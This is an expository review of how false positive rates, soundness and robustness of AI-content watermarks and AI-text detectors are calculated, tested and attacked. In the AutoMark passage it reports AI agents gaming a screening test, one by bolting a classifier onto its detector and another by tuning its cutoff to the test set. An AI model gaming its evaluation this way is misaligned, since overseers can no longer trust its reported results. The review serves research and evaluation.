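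With both changes, the measured rates matched the calculated ones at every setting except h = 0, where the watermark uses one green list for the whole text. There, the measured FPR stayed slightly above the calculated one. This may be because a key that happens to make common words like "the" and "of" green raises the green count in almost every English text, and ten keys are too few to average this out.

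Fernandez and colleagues describe their control of the FPR as close to perfect even below one in a million. Their counts can't show that directly, since a million results should contain only about one false positive at that rate. By the rule of 30, a million results can measure an FPR to within about 30% only if the rate is at least 3 in 100,000. Below that, the argument depends on the design of the test. This argument is much stronger than before, because a detector that scores each combination once is no longer affected by how repetitive the text is.

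A reliable threshold also makes it possible to measure how much watermarked text the test misses. At an FPR of 10⁻⁵ and h = 4, the repaired test caught 44% of a chat model's unedited answers with δ = 2, and 88% with δ = 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98% with δ = 2 at a similar nominal FPR, but they used a different model and had it continue news articles, so the repair explains at most part of the difference.

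### A bound on accidental lines

Repetition is also a concern for other detectors. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models*, hide a message of 16 to 32 bits, such as a user's ID, by treating it as the slope and intercept of a line. They define the line over a finite field, a number system with only q = 2ⁿ values. For each block of n tokens, the key and the preceding token determine an x-coordinate. The software calculates the matching y-coordinate on the line and writes its n bits into the block, with a green token for 1 and a red token for 0.

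The detector recovers one point from each block and looks for the line that passes through the most points. It reports a watermark if that line contains at least τ points. In unmarked text the points should be scattered at random, and with N points the FPR should be no higher than:

C(N, τ) / q^(τ − 2)

There are q² non-vertical lines, and the probability that τ particular points all lie on a given one is 1/q^τ. Multiplying these two numbers by the number of ways to choose τ points gives the bound.

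Janas and colleagues tested it on 6,791 human-written answers from a public dataset, each at least 208 tokens long. They used one random key for each message size. The table gives their rates as numbers of texts.

| Message size | Points needed (τ) | Calculated bound on FPR | False positives expected, at most | False positives found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 26.6 | 35 |
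| 16 bits | 6 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.36 | 2 |
| 20 bits | 4 | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 31.4 | 32 |
| 20 bits | 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.10 | 1 |
| 24 bits | 4 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.96 | 3 |
| 24 bits | 5 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 3 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 29.6 | 31 |
| 32 bits | 4 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 0 |

The measured FPR exceeded the bound in seven of the eight rows, but most of these differences could easily be chance. Finding 32 false positives where the bound allows 31.4 is no evidence against it. Finding 35 where it allows 26.6 would happen by chance about 7% of the time, and the rows with two or three false positives are about equally weak as evidence. The 24-bit row with τ = 5 is different, because if the bound were correct, the chance of even one false positive there would be about 1 in 1,600. Even allowing for this being the most extreme of eight rows, it is good evidence that real text doesn't behave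 like random points.

Janas and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They consider the formula adequate for choosing thresholds at target FPRs of 1% and 0.1%. For stricter targets, they recommend confirming the threshold on real text, and they call their own test "underpowered" for predicted rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸. Confirming the bound of 9 × 10⁻⁸ would require testing about 33 million human texts without a false positive.

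They attribute the excess to departures from independence and uniformity, and repetition may again contribute. Their search counts an exact copy of a point as another point, so four identical blocks and one unrelated block make a "line" of five. A long run of line breaks would produce such copies. They say removing copies might recover more messages, but leave a full evaluation for later.

### Searching many keys

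A developer who wants to know which user generated a text can give every user a different key. The detector then tries all the keys and reports the one with the strongest match. Each try is another chance of a false positive. If the FPR for one key is p and the results for different keys are independent, the FPR for M keys is:

1 − (1 − p)^M

With a false positive rate of one in a million per key, an unmarked essay has about a 9.5% chance of matching at least one user's key if there are 100,000 users, and a 63% chance if there are a million. Each false match would also give the provider a specific user to accuse.

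The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the target FPR by the number of tests and works even if the tests are not independent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend it for detectors with several keys, and Janas and colleagues recommend it for a detector that searches several windows of a text and keeps the best result. To keep an overall FPR of one in a million with 100,000 keys, the FPR for each key has to be 10⁻¹¹. In the example with 256 tokens, this raises the threshold from 99 green tokens to 114.

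The normal approximation would set the second threshold at 111, where the exact FPR per key is about twelve times the target. For a target of one in a million, the same approximation was off by a factor of only 3.5. Searching many keys therefore requires FPRs per key so low that approximations are least accurate and nobody can check them by counting false positives.

The higher threshold also means more misses. Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 100 watermarked texts each and extrapolated to larger numbers of users by adding keys that no text used. At an overall false positive rate of one in a million, they could identify the right user among 100,000 about half the time, provided nobody had edited the text.

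In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, Fu and Russell (2025) measured the FPR when a developer doesn't hold it fixed. They chose thresholds on 500 marked and unmarked texts and tested them on another 500. The detector wrongly flagged 17.8% of the unmarked texts with 20 possible keys and 29.5% with 2,000. Both rates are far too high for accusing anyone. The FPR rose much less than the hundredfold increase in keys because Fu and Russell chose new thresholds for each number of keys and so could accept more misses to limit false positives.

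Their solution is to use some tokens for a single key that all users share. That part of the watermark shows only whether the text is marked, and its FPR doesn't depend on the number of users. The other tokens carry the user's ID. With 1,000 IDs, this reduced the FPR from 23.1% to 10.9%. Because fewer tokens carried the ID, the share of texts for which the detector got everything right, including the user, fell from 75.4% to 71.5%.

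### Gaussian noise and fair coins in images

Calculating a false positive rate for an image watermark requires a different kind of assumption. A text watermark's green list is random by design, but most image detectors use a neural network to extract numbers from a picture, and nobody chose how those numbers are distributed.

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes Tree-Ring, a watermark for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Tree-Ring writes a pattern of rings into the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which gives the strengths of the waves that make up the noise. The detector runs the model backwards to estimate a picture's starting noise and measures how far it is from the pattern. An unusually small distance indicates a watermark.

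To turn the distance into a p-value, Wen and colleagues assumed that running the model backwards on an unmarked picture produces independent Gaussian noise. Under that assumption, the squared distance follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. They called the result "a rigorous P-value" and supported the assumption with a bell-shaped histogram of the values recovered from one natural image. But a histogram shows only how often each value occurs. It would look the same even if neighboring values were strongly related, which would violate the formula's requirement that they be independent. Their main detection results didn't depend on this formula. For those, they generated 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images per run and reported the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

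*The Stable Signature* (2023) describes an image generator whose last stage writes a fixed message of 48 bits into each picture. A neural network reads 48 bits from any picture, and the detector counts how many agree with the message. The false positive calculation treats the bits from an unmarked picture as 48 tosses of a fair coin. Under that assumption, 41 or more bits would agree in about three of every ten million unmarked pictures.

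The same paper tests the assumption and states that it "is not true in practice". Some bits come out as 1 much more often than as 0, whatever the picture shows. Fernandez's doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), reports that one bit averaged 0.95, where a fair coin would average 0.5. The remedy is whitening, a linear transformation that removes the average bias and the correlations between the network's outputs. It is calculated from the outputs on unmarked pictures. After whitening, the most biased bit averaged 0.68, compared with a highest average of 0.52 in a simulation with 5,000 random messages.

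The effect of such a bias depends on the message. If the message has a 1 where the network tends to read a 1, unmarked pictures match that bit too often. In an extreme case where each of the 48 bits matched 68% of the time, 0.5% of unmarked pictures would match the message in at least 41 bits, more than 10,000 times the calculated rate. A message chosen at random would match some of the biases and not others, so most of the effect would cancel out.

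### A million unmarked images

Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, tested several of these calculations so they could compare watermarks at very low FPRs. They ran the detectors of Stable Signature, TrustMark and VideoSeal on a million images. TrustMark and VideoSeal use neural networks to add a mark to finished content. For Stable Signature, they began with a version without whitening. The outputs of all three networks were heavily biased, correlated or both.

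With ten random keys, the measured FPRs still agreed with the calculated ones. Gesny and colleagues then built the worst key for each detector by matching it to the network's biases. With these keys, the detectors flagged about 1% of the unmarked images at a threshold with a calculated FPR of one in a million. Averaging over random keys would have hidden this 10,000-fold error. Unmarked images also score high with such a key, so a careless or dishonest developer could use one to make a watermark look very robust.

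They then whitened the outputs of all three detectors. The measured and calculated FPRs now agreed for the random keys and the worst key, down to about one in a million. They repeated the test on a second collection of a million images. The second test is more convincing because they had calculated the whitening from the first collection.

The evidence is weaker at the lowest rates than the agreement suggests. At an FPR of one in a million, a million images should produce about one false positive for each key, and one false positive is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7 in a million. Gesny and colleagues give a margin of error based on Hoeffding's inequality, but for a million images it is about 0.14 percentage points, more than a thousand times the rate being tested. They acknowledge that they could verify the calculation only down to about one in a million, and that going lower would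 take an unattainable number of images.

Tests on far fewer images showed that Tree-Ring's p-values were wrong. The Fourier transform of ordinary noise is symmetrical, so half of its values determine the other half, but the formula counted all of them as separate evidence. The same kind of repetition occurs in the text in which every pair of tokens appears twice. This mistake made the p-values wrong even for perfect Gaussian noise. Gesny and colleagues corrected it, which made the p-values accurate for simulated noise, but the p-values for 1,300 real photographs were still much too low. Running the model backwards on a real photograph evidently does not produce independent Gaussian noise. The problem was worse for RoBIN, a relative of Tree-Ring that adds its pattern partway through generation. Gesny and colleagues couldn't repair its detector, so they left it out of their comparison.

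### Encrypted bits

Gaussian Shading, another watermark in the starting noise, avoids the problem by encrypting its message with a stream cipher, which combines each bit with a bit from a long pseudorandom sequence. It uses the encrypted bits to choose the noise. The detector estimates the noise, reads the bits and decrypts them. The bits it reads from an unmarked picture may be as biased as those of any other detector, but decryption flips about half of them in a pattern unrelated to the picture, so each decrypted bit is equally likely to match the message or not. The calculation can then use the fair-coin formula.

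Gesny and colleagues accept this argument and consider Gaussian Shading the only watermark of its kind in their comparison that has a sound p-value. They did not measure its FPR on a large set of images, so they are relying on the properties of the cipher.

The argument works best for a fixed picture and a random key. Gesny and colleagues distinguish that case from a fixed key and a random picture. The first is easier to calculate because the developers know exactly how they draw keys, whereas nobody has a complete statistical description of photographs. Gesny and colleagues derived a correct p-value for Tree-Ring in this way, with the picture fixed and the rings random. But a provider that has used one key for years is in the second situation, and an FPR that is correct on average over all keys may be too low or too high for its own key. In the tests by Lee and Cho described earlier, the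 FPR of one noise-based watermark varied from key to key by more than chance would explain. Proofs about watermarks usually average over random keys too.

### Rates that no test can reach

Despite these failures, there is a strong case for calculating FPRs, because some uses need rates too low to check by counting in practice. Gesny and colleagues argue that a detector for a social network or a search engine has to check billions of images, so its FPR must be extremely low, and they report detection rates at an FPR of 10⁻¹⁰. To support that figure by counting, a tester would have to test 30 billion unmarked images and get no false positives. At 1,000 images a second, the test would take almost a year, and the tester would have to be sure that none of the images carried the mark. A provider with 100,000 user keys needs even lower rates for each key.

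A calculation can also be tested at rates high enough to measure. If the p-values are correct, 1% of negatives have one below 0.01, and a few thousand negatives are enough to see whether this is roughly true. The tests on Wikipedia texts and on photographs exposed the errors this way and led to specific repairs, after which the calculations passed the same tests. When a detector has only a counted FPR, there is no comparable way to learn about rates too low for the test set to measure.

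The remaining risk comes from rare and unusual items. Suppose that one text in ten million consists mostly of a repeated symbol, and that a detector without the single-scoring rule flags such texts for a quarter of all keys. These texts alone would give the detector an average FPR of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. A test on a million texts would probably include none of them, so it would not reveal that the calculated rate was too low. A provider that relied on the calculated rate of 10⁻¹⁰ would then have at least 250 times as many false positives as it expected. Scoring each combination only once removes this risk for any text. Whitening offers less protection because it corrects the network's average behavior on the images used to calculate the correction, and a blank page or a medical scan may be very different from those images.

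## What cryptographic proofs cover

Cryptographers try to prove that a watermark behaves well on every possible input. Each proof covers only one property under stated conditions, so "provably secure" means little unless the reader knows which property and conditions.

### Soundness, undetectability and robustness

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, give the standard definitions. Soundness limits false positives. For every fixed text y, a detector with a randomly drawn secret key k almost never flags y:

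Pr over k [Detect(k, y) = true] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the size of the keys. A negligible quantity, negl(λ), shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other inverse power of λ as λ grows. The formula covers any text chosen before the key, even a page of dots. It doesn't cover text made from watermarked output, because that text depends on the key.

Undetectability means that nobody without the secret key can tell marked output from ordinary output. Any program A that runs in a reasonable time and has to guess which of the two it has received does hardly better than a coin:

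|Pr[A guesses correctly] − 1/2| ≤ negl(λ)

This also protects quality. If the watermark made essays noticeably duller, A could use the dullness to guess.

Robustness means that the detector still finds the mark in marked content x after a permitted change E:

Pr[Detect(k, E(x)) = true] ≥ 1 − negl(λ)

What a proof covers depends on which changes it permits. Typically, each bit of the hidden signal may flip independently with some fixed probability.

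### An undetectable watermark for text

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a watermark based on the random numbers that a language model already uses to generate text. Suppose the software writes text as bits, and the next bit should be 1 with probability p. Normally, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is at most p. With the watermark, it starts a response the same way, until it has made enough random choices that the same opening is unlikely ever to recur. It then calculates each u from a secret key, the opening and the bit's position.

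Without the key, these numbers look random, and so does the text. The detector recalculates them and checks whether the bits follow them more closely than they would by chance. A green list, by contrast, leaves a bias that someone can notice by requesting enough text.

Changing one word of the opening changes all the later numbers. To limit this weakness, Christ, Gunn and Zamir restart the process at intervals, so the detector needs only one sufficiently long unaltered passage. An editor who changes a word in every sentence can still remove the mark.

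### How a PRC watermark works

Christ and Gunn's 2024 pseudorandom error-correcting code (PRC) tolerates scattered changes. An error-correcting code adds redundancy so that a reader can recover a message after some of its bits have flipped. A PRC's bits also look random to anyone without the secret key.

The practical version uses parity checks. Each check is a secret list of t positions, often only three, where a codeword has an even number of 1s. To write a mark, the software draws a random codeword, flips a small share of its bits, and adds a fixed random string called a pad, which flips the bits wherever the pad has a 1. To read the mark, the detector removes the pad and counts the checks that come out even. In unmarked content, about half of them do. In marked content with a share ω of wrong bits, each check comes out even with probability:

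(1 + (1 − 2ω)^t) / 2

Wang and colleagues measured an ω of 7.4% for images, so with t = 3, about 81% of the checks have even parity. With 16,000 checks, the threshold under Christ and Gunn's rule is about 59%.

The detector is sound because of the pad. Combining the bits of any text, however repetitive, with a random pad gives a random string, so each check is a fair coin toss. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that 59% of 16,000 independent tosses come out even is below 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

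In images, the codeword sets the signs of the generator's starting noise, as Gunn, Zhao and Song proposed. In text, each codeword bit replaces a coin toss in choosing the next bit. If the next bit should be 1 with probability 30%, the software writes a 1 with probability 60% when the codeword bit is 1, and never when it is 0. The overall probability of a 1 is still 30%, and the written bit matches the codeword bit 80% of the time. When the model assigns 99% probability to one value of the next bit, the two match only 51% of the time, so that bit carries almost no signal.

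Robustness requires text with enough randomness. Wang and colleagues built the text version of the watermark with a 7-billion-parameter model and found that readable prose did not have enough. At a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the model's choices are), the detector could not find the watermark. At 1.4, the detector found it in 60% of outputs, but the model often mixed languages.

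### The average key and the key in use

Soundness is an average over keys, and as with the image detectors, a good average can hide a bad key. Let g(k) be the FPR of key k on the texts that the detector meets. If a random key flags each text with probability at most α, then the average of g(k) over all keys is also at most α. Markov's inequality limits how many keys can be much worse, because if more than a fraction 1/c of the keys had an FPR above cα, those keys alone would push the average above α:

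Pr over k [g(k) > cα] ≤ 1/c

A false positive rate that averages one in a million across keys could be 0.1% for one key in a thousand and zero for the rest.

*AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately bad watermark. The key splits the vocabulary at random into a hundred classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token is in the first class. Over random keys, each text has at most a 1% chance of a false flag. But a provider whose key puts the full stop in the first class will flag most human writing.

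To keep the FPR at or below α for all but a fraction β of keys, a detector can divide its p-values by β, which holds its average FPR across keys to at most αβ. For β = 5%, the p-values become 20 times larger. On paraphrased text, this correction lowered the TPR by an average of 16 percentage points compared with the smallest correction that passed the tests described below. The PRC in the example above needs no such correction because its average FPR is below 10⁻¹⁰⁹, so at most one key in 10⁵⁰ can have an FPR above 10⁻⁵⁹.

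### Testing a claim across keys

In AutoMark (September 2026), AI agents design text watermarks and statistical tests screen the designs. One test runs the detector on 200 unmarked texts with 20,000 random keys each. At a threshold of 0.1%, about 20 keys should flag each text. The test rejects the watermark if more than about 40 keys flag any one text. The page of dots from the previous section would fail this test because a quarter of keys would flag it.

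Another test draws 1,000 keys and runs each on 20,000 unmarked texts, half of them chatbot replies and half Wikipedia articles in ten languages. It rejects the watermark if clearly more than 5% of the keys have a false positive rate above the nominal rate.

The agents had exploited an earlier version of the test that used one key and 5,000 English human texts. One agent added an ordinary AI-text classifier to its watermark detector. The combined detector passed on human writing but flagged 31% of unwatermarked chatbot replies at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. Testing across keys exposes this, because the classifier flags the same texts whatever the key. Another agent set its cutoff just below the fifth-lowest p-value in the test set, so that only four human texts fell under it.

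Together, the two soundness tests wrongly reject a valid watermark at most one time in a thousand. A pass is inconclusive, as Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge. Their strictest threshold is 0.1%, so a watermark with a nominal false positive rate of one in a million could still pass if its actual rate were a hundred times higher.

Rejection can also have a harmless cause. A perfectly calibrated detector has an average FPR of exactly α, so if the FPR varies between keys, some keys are above α, possibly by very little. The strict criterion counts all of these keys as bad. Gloaguen and colleagues' implementations of Aaronson's watermark and SynthID failed the test on individual keys, and 23 of the agents' 52 designs would have failed without a correction. Most of the failures were small, since multiplying the p-values by 1.08 or less was enough for all but one of the 52 designs.

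### Parameters and key generation

A proof can mislead if the theorem is false, or if the theorem is true but one of its conditions doesn't hold. Readers can find a false theorem by checking the derivation, but they have to examine the system as built to find a failed condition.

Wang and colleagues found an algebra error in Christ and Gunn's derivation that made the upper limit on t too high. At one setting, the original formula allows values up to 19 and the corrected one only up to 14. The error affects the choice of parameters but not the general theorem.

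A PRC can have a public key that lets anyone write codewords and a secret key that a detector needs to read them. The proof of undetectability assumes that nobody can work out the secret checks from the public key. This assumption is plausible for long codes with large t, but the image watermark uses 16,384 bits and usually t = 3, so an attacker can tabulate the rows of the public matrix and look for three that cancel out. Wang and colleagues recovered an average of 5.8 of the nearly 16,000 checks. With 16 images per key, this was enough to recognize marked images 93% of the time without false positives.

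The proof also assumes properly random keys. The published procedure creates most rows of the public matrix by adding a few earlier rows, and at t = 3, almost every key had some identical rows. When two rows are identical, the corresponding codeword bits differ only because of noise. At the measured error rate, these bits agree 86% of the time instead of 50%, so an attacker only has to look for such pairs.

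Another attack targets robustness. The attacker works out which bits the software flipped when it wrote the mark, then flips only other bits, so none of the new changes undo the earlier ones. This defeats a decoder that could handle the same number of random changes. For the image watermark, the attack takes fewer than 2⁶⁰ operations.

All these attacks start from the public key, so in this form they do not work against a provider that keeps both keys secret. None of them affects soundness, so the bound of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ still holds.

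Wang and colleagues recommend generating the secret checks first and deriving the public matrix from them, which makes duplicate rows very unlikely. They also recommend more noise, larger t and longer codewords. But the usual security target is that an attack should require 2¹²⁸ operations, and meeting that target for the attack on robustness takes codewords of more than 2²⁴ bits, or about 17 million. The longest text outputs they considered, at 32,768 tokens, hold about a million bits, and the largest images hold 65,536.

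### A ceiling on tampering

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved a limit that no choice of parameters can overcome. Suppose the hidden signal consists of symbols from an alphabet of size q, and an attacker replaces every symbol with a random one. By chance, about 1/q of the symbols stay the same, so the attacker changes a share of about:

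1 − 1/q

The result is a random string with no trace of the original. No detector can be both sound and robust to this much change, because soundness requires it not to flag the string and robustness requires it to flag it. For bits, the limit on the share of changes is one half. Accepting more false positives improves detection only in proportion, since a detector that flags 10% of random strings also catches 10% of these attacks. Francati and colleagues also constructed codes that tolerate any smaller share of changes, so the limit is exact.

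The theorem's limit applies to changes in the hidden signal, which may have little to do with how much a person notices. If the symbols were tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit would be 99.998% of the tokens, far more than ordinary editing changes. For bits hidden in an image, the limit is much easier to reach. Francati and colleagues cropped and resized pictures with the PRC watermark, which flipped about half of the signs in the starting noise. The pictures looked intact, but the decoder consistently failed to recover the codeword. A proof of robustness to 40% random bit flips would still be true, but it would not cover this edit.

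### Copying a message without reading it

Gesny and Giboulot (2026) argue in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* that encrypting a watermark's message does not stop forgery. They consider a provider that uses one key and gives each user a different message. An attacker who wants to frame a user called Camille takes one of her images, runs the generator backwards on it and reads the signs of the starting noise, which are the encrypted message. Without decrypting the message, the attacker draws new noise values, gives them Camille's signs and generates a different picture, which the detector then attributes to Camille. Gesny and Giboulot consider the PRC watermark and Gaussian Shading highly insecure against this attack.

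The attack doesn't contradict any of the proofs. Soundness covers only content made independently of the key, and the forged picture depends on the key because its signs were copied from Camille's image. Robustness even helps the attacker, because the detector tolerates errors in the copied signs. With a public-key PRC, anyone who has the public key can put a valid mark on a picture without copying one.

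The attacker needs a way to estimate the starting noise and to generate pictures from chosen noise. Gesny and Giboulot assume that an employee has leaked the whole system except the key. They hide the codeword behind a secret rotation of the noise, so the signs of the noise values no longer reveal it. They measure security by the number of marked images an attacker needs to estimate the key.

### Watermarks in the Sand

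*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) proves an impossibility theorem about attackers who may change the content as much as they like, provided it stays good. The attacker has two tools, which the theorem treats as black boxes, or oracles. A quality oracle judges whether an output is still an acceptable response to the prompt. A perturbation oracle makes small changes that usually preserve quality. The attacker changes the watermarked output a little, keeps the new version if it is good enough, and repeats.

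The removal attack is a random walk through the acceptable responses. If the walk can reach enough of them and runs long enough, its endpoint hardly depends on its starting point. The final output is then nearly independent of the key. A sound detector will not flag such output, so soundness makes removal possible, as with the ceiling on tampering.

The quality oracle is a realistic assumption for much everyday content, since another AI model can grade an essay and a programmer can run tests on code. The assumption is more doubtful for a long factual report, because small mistakes that the judge misses accumulate over thousands of steps.

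The perturbation oracle is harder to assess. An essay has an enormous number of good versions connected by small edits. A short factual answer has few, though it also leaves little room for a watermark. Francati and colleagues point out that the theorem does not specify how many steps removal takes, so an attack could be possible in principle but take too many steps in practice. A single rewrite is often not enough to remove a watermark. Of the agents' designs that Gloaguen and colleagues tested on new prompts, the most robust was still detectable in 82% of English replies after another AI model had paraphrased them, at a nominal FPR of 1%. This result provides little evidence about whether the watermark would survive a thousand rewrites.

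The walk also preserves quality but not content. A student who needs any good essay on the French Revolution can use whatever it produces, but the theorem is much less useful to someone who wants to pass off a particular fabricated photograph as genuine, because the walk may change what the photograph shows.

### A proof of resistance to removal

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, October 2026) proves that a watermark can resist removal by attackers who can make only limited changes. Its starting point is that an undetectable watermark can still be easy to remove. In the PRC image watermark, each bit is the sign of a noise value, so an attacker can flip the signs of the values closest to zero while barely changing the noise. An earlier defense hid the signs with a secret rotation of the noise and was proved secure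 against attackers who could not query the detector.

Some providers now offer public detectors, and Lee and Chang showed that the earlier defense fails against an attacker who can use one. The attacker adds random noise to a marked sample many times, keeps the versions that escape detection, and uses the pattern in them to estimate the rotation. At the size of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a common image generator, the attack took 268 million queries and about 23 hours on five graphics processors. The attacker has to estimate the rotation only once because it stays the same.

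Their own watermark uses a new rotation for every image. Half of the hidden signal carries a random number, protected by a long-term rotation, and the detector uses that number to reconstruct the new rotation for the other half. The half with the new rotation tolerates fewer errors, so it normally fails first. The detector's answers then reveal almost nothing about the long-term rotation. For any efficient attacker who changes the starting noise by at most a distance ε, they proved:

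Pr[attacker removes the mark with ε] ≤ Pr[random noise of size √2·ε removes it] + negl(λ)

The factor √2 arises because an attacker may be able to concentrate the whole change on one half of the signal, while random noise spreads its energy over both halves. The noise therefore needs twice the energy to have the same effect on one half. Energy is the square of size, so the noise has to be √2 times larger.

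This guarantee depends on how well the mark survives random noise. If random noise of size √2·ε usually erases the mark, the theorem gives no useful protection at ε. The theorem also measures change in the starting noise, so it offers no protection against an edit like the crop that flipped half of the signs. It is therefore compatible with *Watermarks in the Sand*, whose attacker can change the original as much as quality allows. In a test on 100 images, the sign-flipping attack at its largest budget removed the single-bit mark from 8%, the same share as random noise of equal size. This fits the theorem, but 100 images are too few to rule out a modest advantage over random noise.

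The proof also assumes that the attacker submits all queries to the detector in one batch, before seeing any answers and before receiving the image to be cleaned. Lee and Chang outline how an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the previous answer could probably recover both rotations, and they suggest limiting the number of queries per account as a practical defense. Finally, the proof assumes a secure PRC. Lee and Chang's implementation takes its code from the image watermark that Wang and colleagues attacked. Lee and Chang keep the PRC key secret, which blocks those attacks in their published form, but the code is still far smaller than Wang and colleagues recommend for a public key.

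## Counting errors of AI-text detectors

Evidence that an AI-text detector has a low false positive rate (FPR) has to come from counting its errors on human writing, because there is no secret key from which to calculate the rate. In the first year after ChatGPT's release, researchers often used fewer than 200 human documents for this. Later tests have covered thousands of essays and, in one case, nearly a million texts, so several of the early figures can now be checked.

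### The 99% claim for scientific prose

In *Distinguishing academic science writing from humans or ChatGPT with over 99% accuracy* (2023), Desaire, Chua and colleagues took 64 articles by scientists from the Perspectives section of the journal *Science* and asked ChatGPT for two texts on the subject of each. They compared the two groups by hand and chose 20 features that seemed to separate them, such as the number of words in a paragraph, the variation in sentence length, and words like "however" and "although", which the scientists used more. They trained XGBoost, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, to classify single paragraphs from these features. They then gave each document the label that most of its paragraphs received.

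Desaire and colleagues tested the finished detector on 60 older articles and 120 new ChatGPT texts. It classified 92% of the paragraphs and all 180 documents correctly. With no errors on 60 human articles, the upper bound on the false positive rate is 4.9%, or about 1 in 20. The overall accuracy of "over 99%" is also slightly higher than the test supports, since 180 correct documents only support an accuracy of at least 98.3%. Desaire and colleagues acknowledge that the test set is small.

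The two groups also differed in format. The numbers of sentences and words per paragraph separated them best, and a typical prompt had asked ChatGPT for a summary of 300 to 400 words. The detector may therefore have learned partly from the effects of the prompt rather than from how ChatGPT writes. Desaire was open about the tool's narrowness, and Lynch (2023), in *Digital tool spots academic text spawned by ChatGPT with 99% accuracy*, quotes her as saying that "to get accuracy, the trade-off is most often generalizability".

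A year later, in *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)*, Desaire, Isom and Hua (2024) retrained the method on 1,000 introductions from ten scientific journals and 1,000 ChatGPT rewrites of them. The retrained detector flagged about 1% of 5,000 other introductions from 2022. A detector with that false positive rate would make no errors on a test of 60 articles 55% of the time, so the first paper's perfect score was not unusual. The 99% figure held only for human writing. When they tested each training document on a model trained without it, the detector correctly classified 99% of the human introductions and 91% of the ChatGPT ones.

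A false positive rate of 1% can be low enough for a survey but too high for accusing individual authors. In the *International Journal of Molecular Sciences*, the detector flagged 2.3% of introductions from late 2023 and 1.1% of those from the start of that year. Desaire, Isom and Hua treat the earlier flags as false positives and subtract their rate from the later one to estimate that ChatGPT was used in 1.2% of the late-2023 introductions. By that estimate, almost half of the introductions flagged in late 2023 were written without ChatGPT, and the detector's output doesn't show which ones.

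Yeadon, Agra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays*, ran five commercial tools on 150 student essays from before ChatGPT and 150 essays by GPT-4. The best tool, ZeroGPT, was right 98% of the time and had a precision of 1.0, meaning that it flagged none of the student essays. With 150 such essays, this gives an upper bound of 2.0% on its false positive rate. Picking the best of five tools after seeing the results also favors a tool that got lucky, so the true rate may well be higher than the observed one.

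### Binoculars and one error in 10,000

Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, catches over 90% of texts from ChatGPT and other models at a false positive rate of 0.01%, its developers reported in 2024. Supporting that false positive rate by counting errors takes about 30,000 human-written texts, with none misclassified as AI-generated.

Mozilla ran the developers' published program on a public collection of 990,000 human and 340,000 AI texts. The program caught 43% of the AI texts and flagged 0.7% of the human ones, 70 times the claimed false positive rate of 0.01%. It flagged nearly 7,000 human texts, while the claimed rate would produce about 99, and chance can't explain a difference that large.

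The lead developer, Abhimanyu Hans, suggested three explanations. Much of the AI text came from older models such as GPT-2, which Binoculars may be worse at catching, though this could only affect how much AI text it missed. The collection might include other languages, but Mozilla saw only English in a casual check. Hans also said that Binoculars works best on texts of about 256 tokens. Mozilla therefore dropped all shorter texts, cut the rest to about that length and ran the program again. The FPR fell to 0.4%, which is still 40 times the claimed rate.

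The labels are the weak point of such a large collection, since nobody can read 990,000 texts to confirm that people wrote them. If 1 in 250 of the "human" texts came from a machine, those mislabeled texts alone could produce a rate of 0.4%. Mozilla doesn't report an audit of the labels, and it accepts that the developers' figures were true of their own test data. Unless someone finds that many labeling errors, the 0.01% rate applies at most to texts like the ones the developers used.

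### Ninety-one essays by non-native speakers

The best-known evidence against AI-text detectors also comes from a small test. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an exam for non-native speakers of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, Schnell reports. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89 of them.

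The seven detectors were tested on the same essays, so the 637 verdicts are not independent. Treating the sample as 91 essays gives a more cautious interval, from about 51% to 71%. Every detector flagged 18 of the 91 essays, a share with an interval from about 12% to 29%. Even 12% is far too high an error rate for accusing students. Ninety-one essays are therefore enough to show that the 2023 versions of these detectors were unfit to judge essays of this kind.

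The essays are not enough to show how detectors treat non-native speakers in general. They come from an existing collection of exam answers, and the confidence interval doesn't account for differences between exam answers and coursework, or between 2023 detectors and later ones. To establish a bias, researchers also need essays that native speakers wrote for a similar task, because a detector could flag everyone too often without being biased.

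Liang and colleagues provided good evidence that the detectors mainly responded to plain wording. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity, which means that a language model could easily predict their wording. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the 91 essays, the average FPR fell to 11.6%, so the detectors flagged the essays less often even though AI had now edited them.

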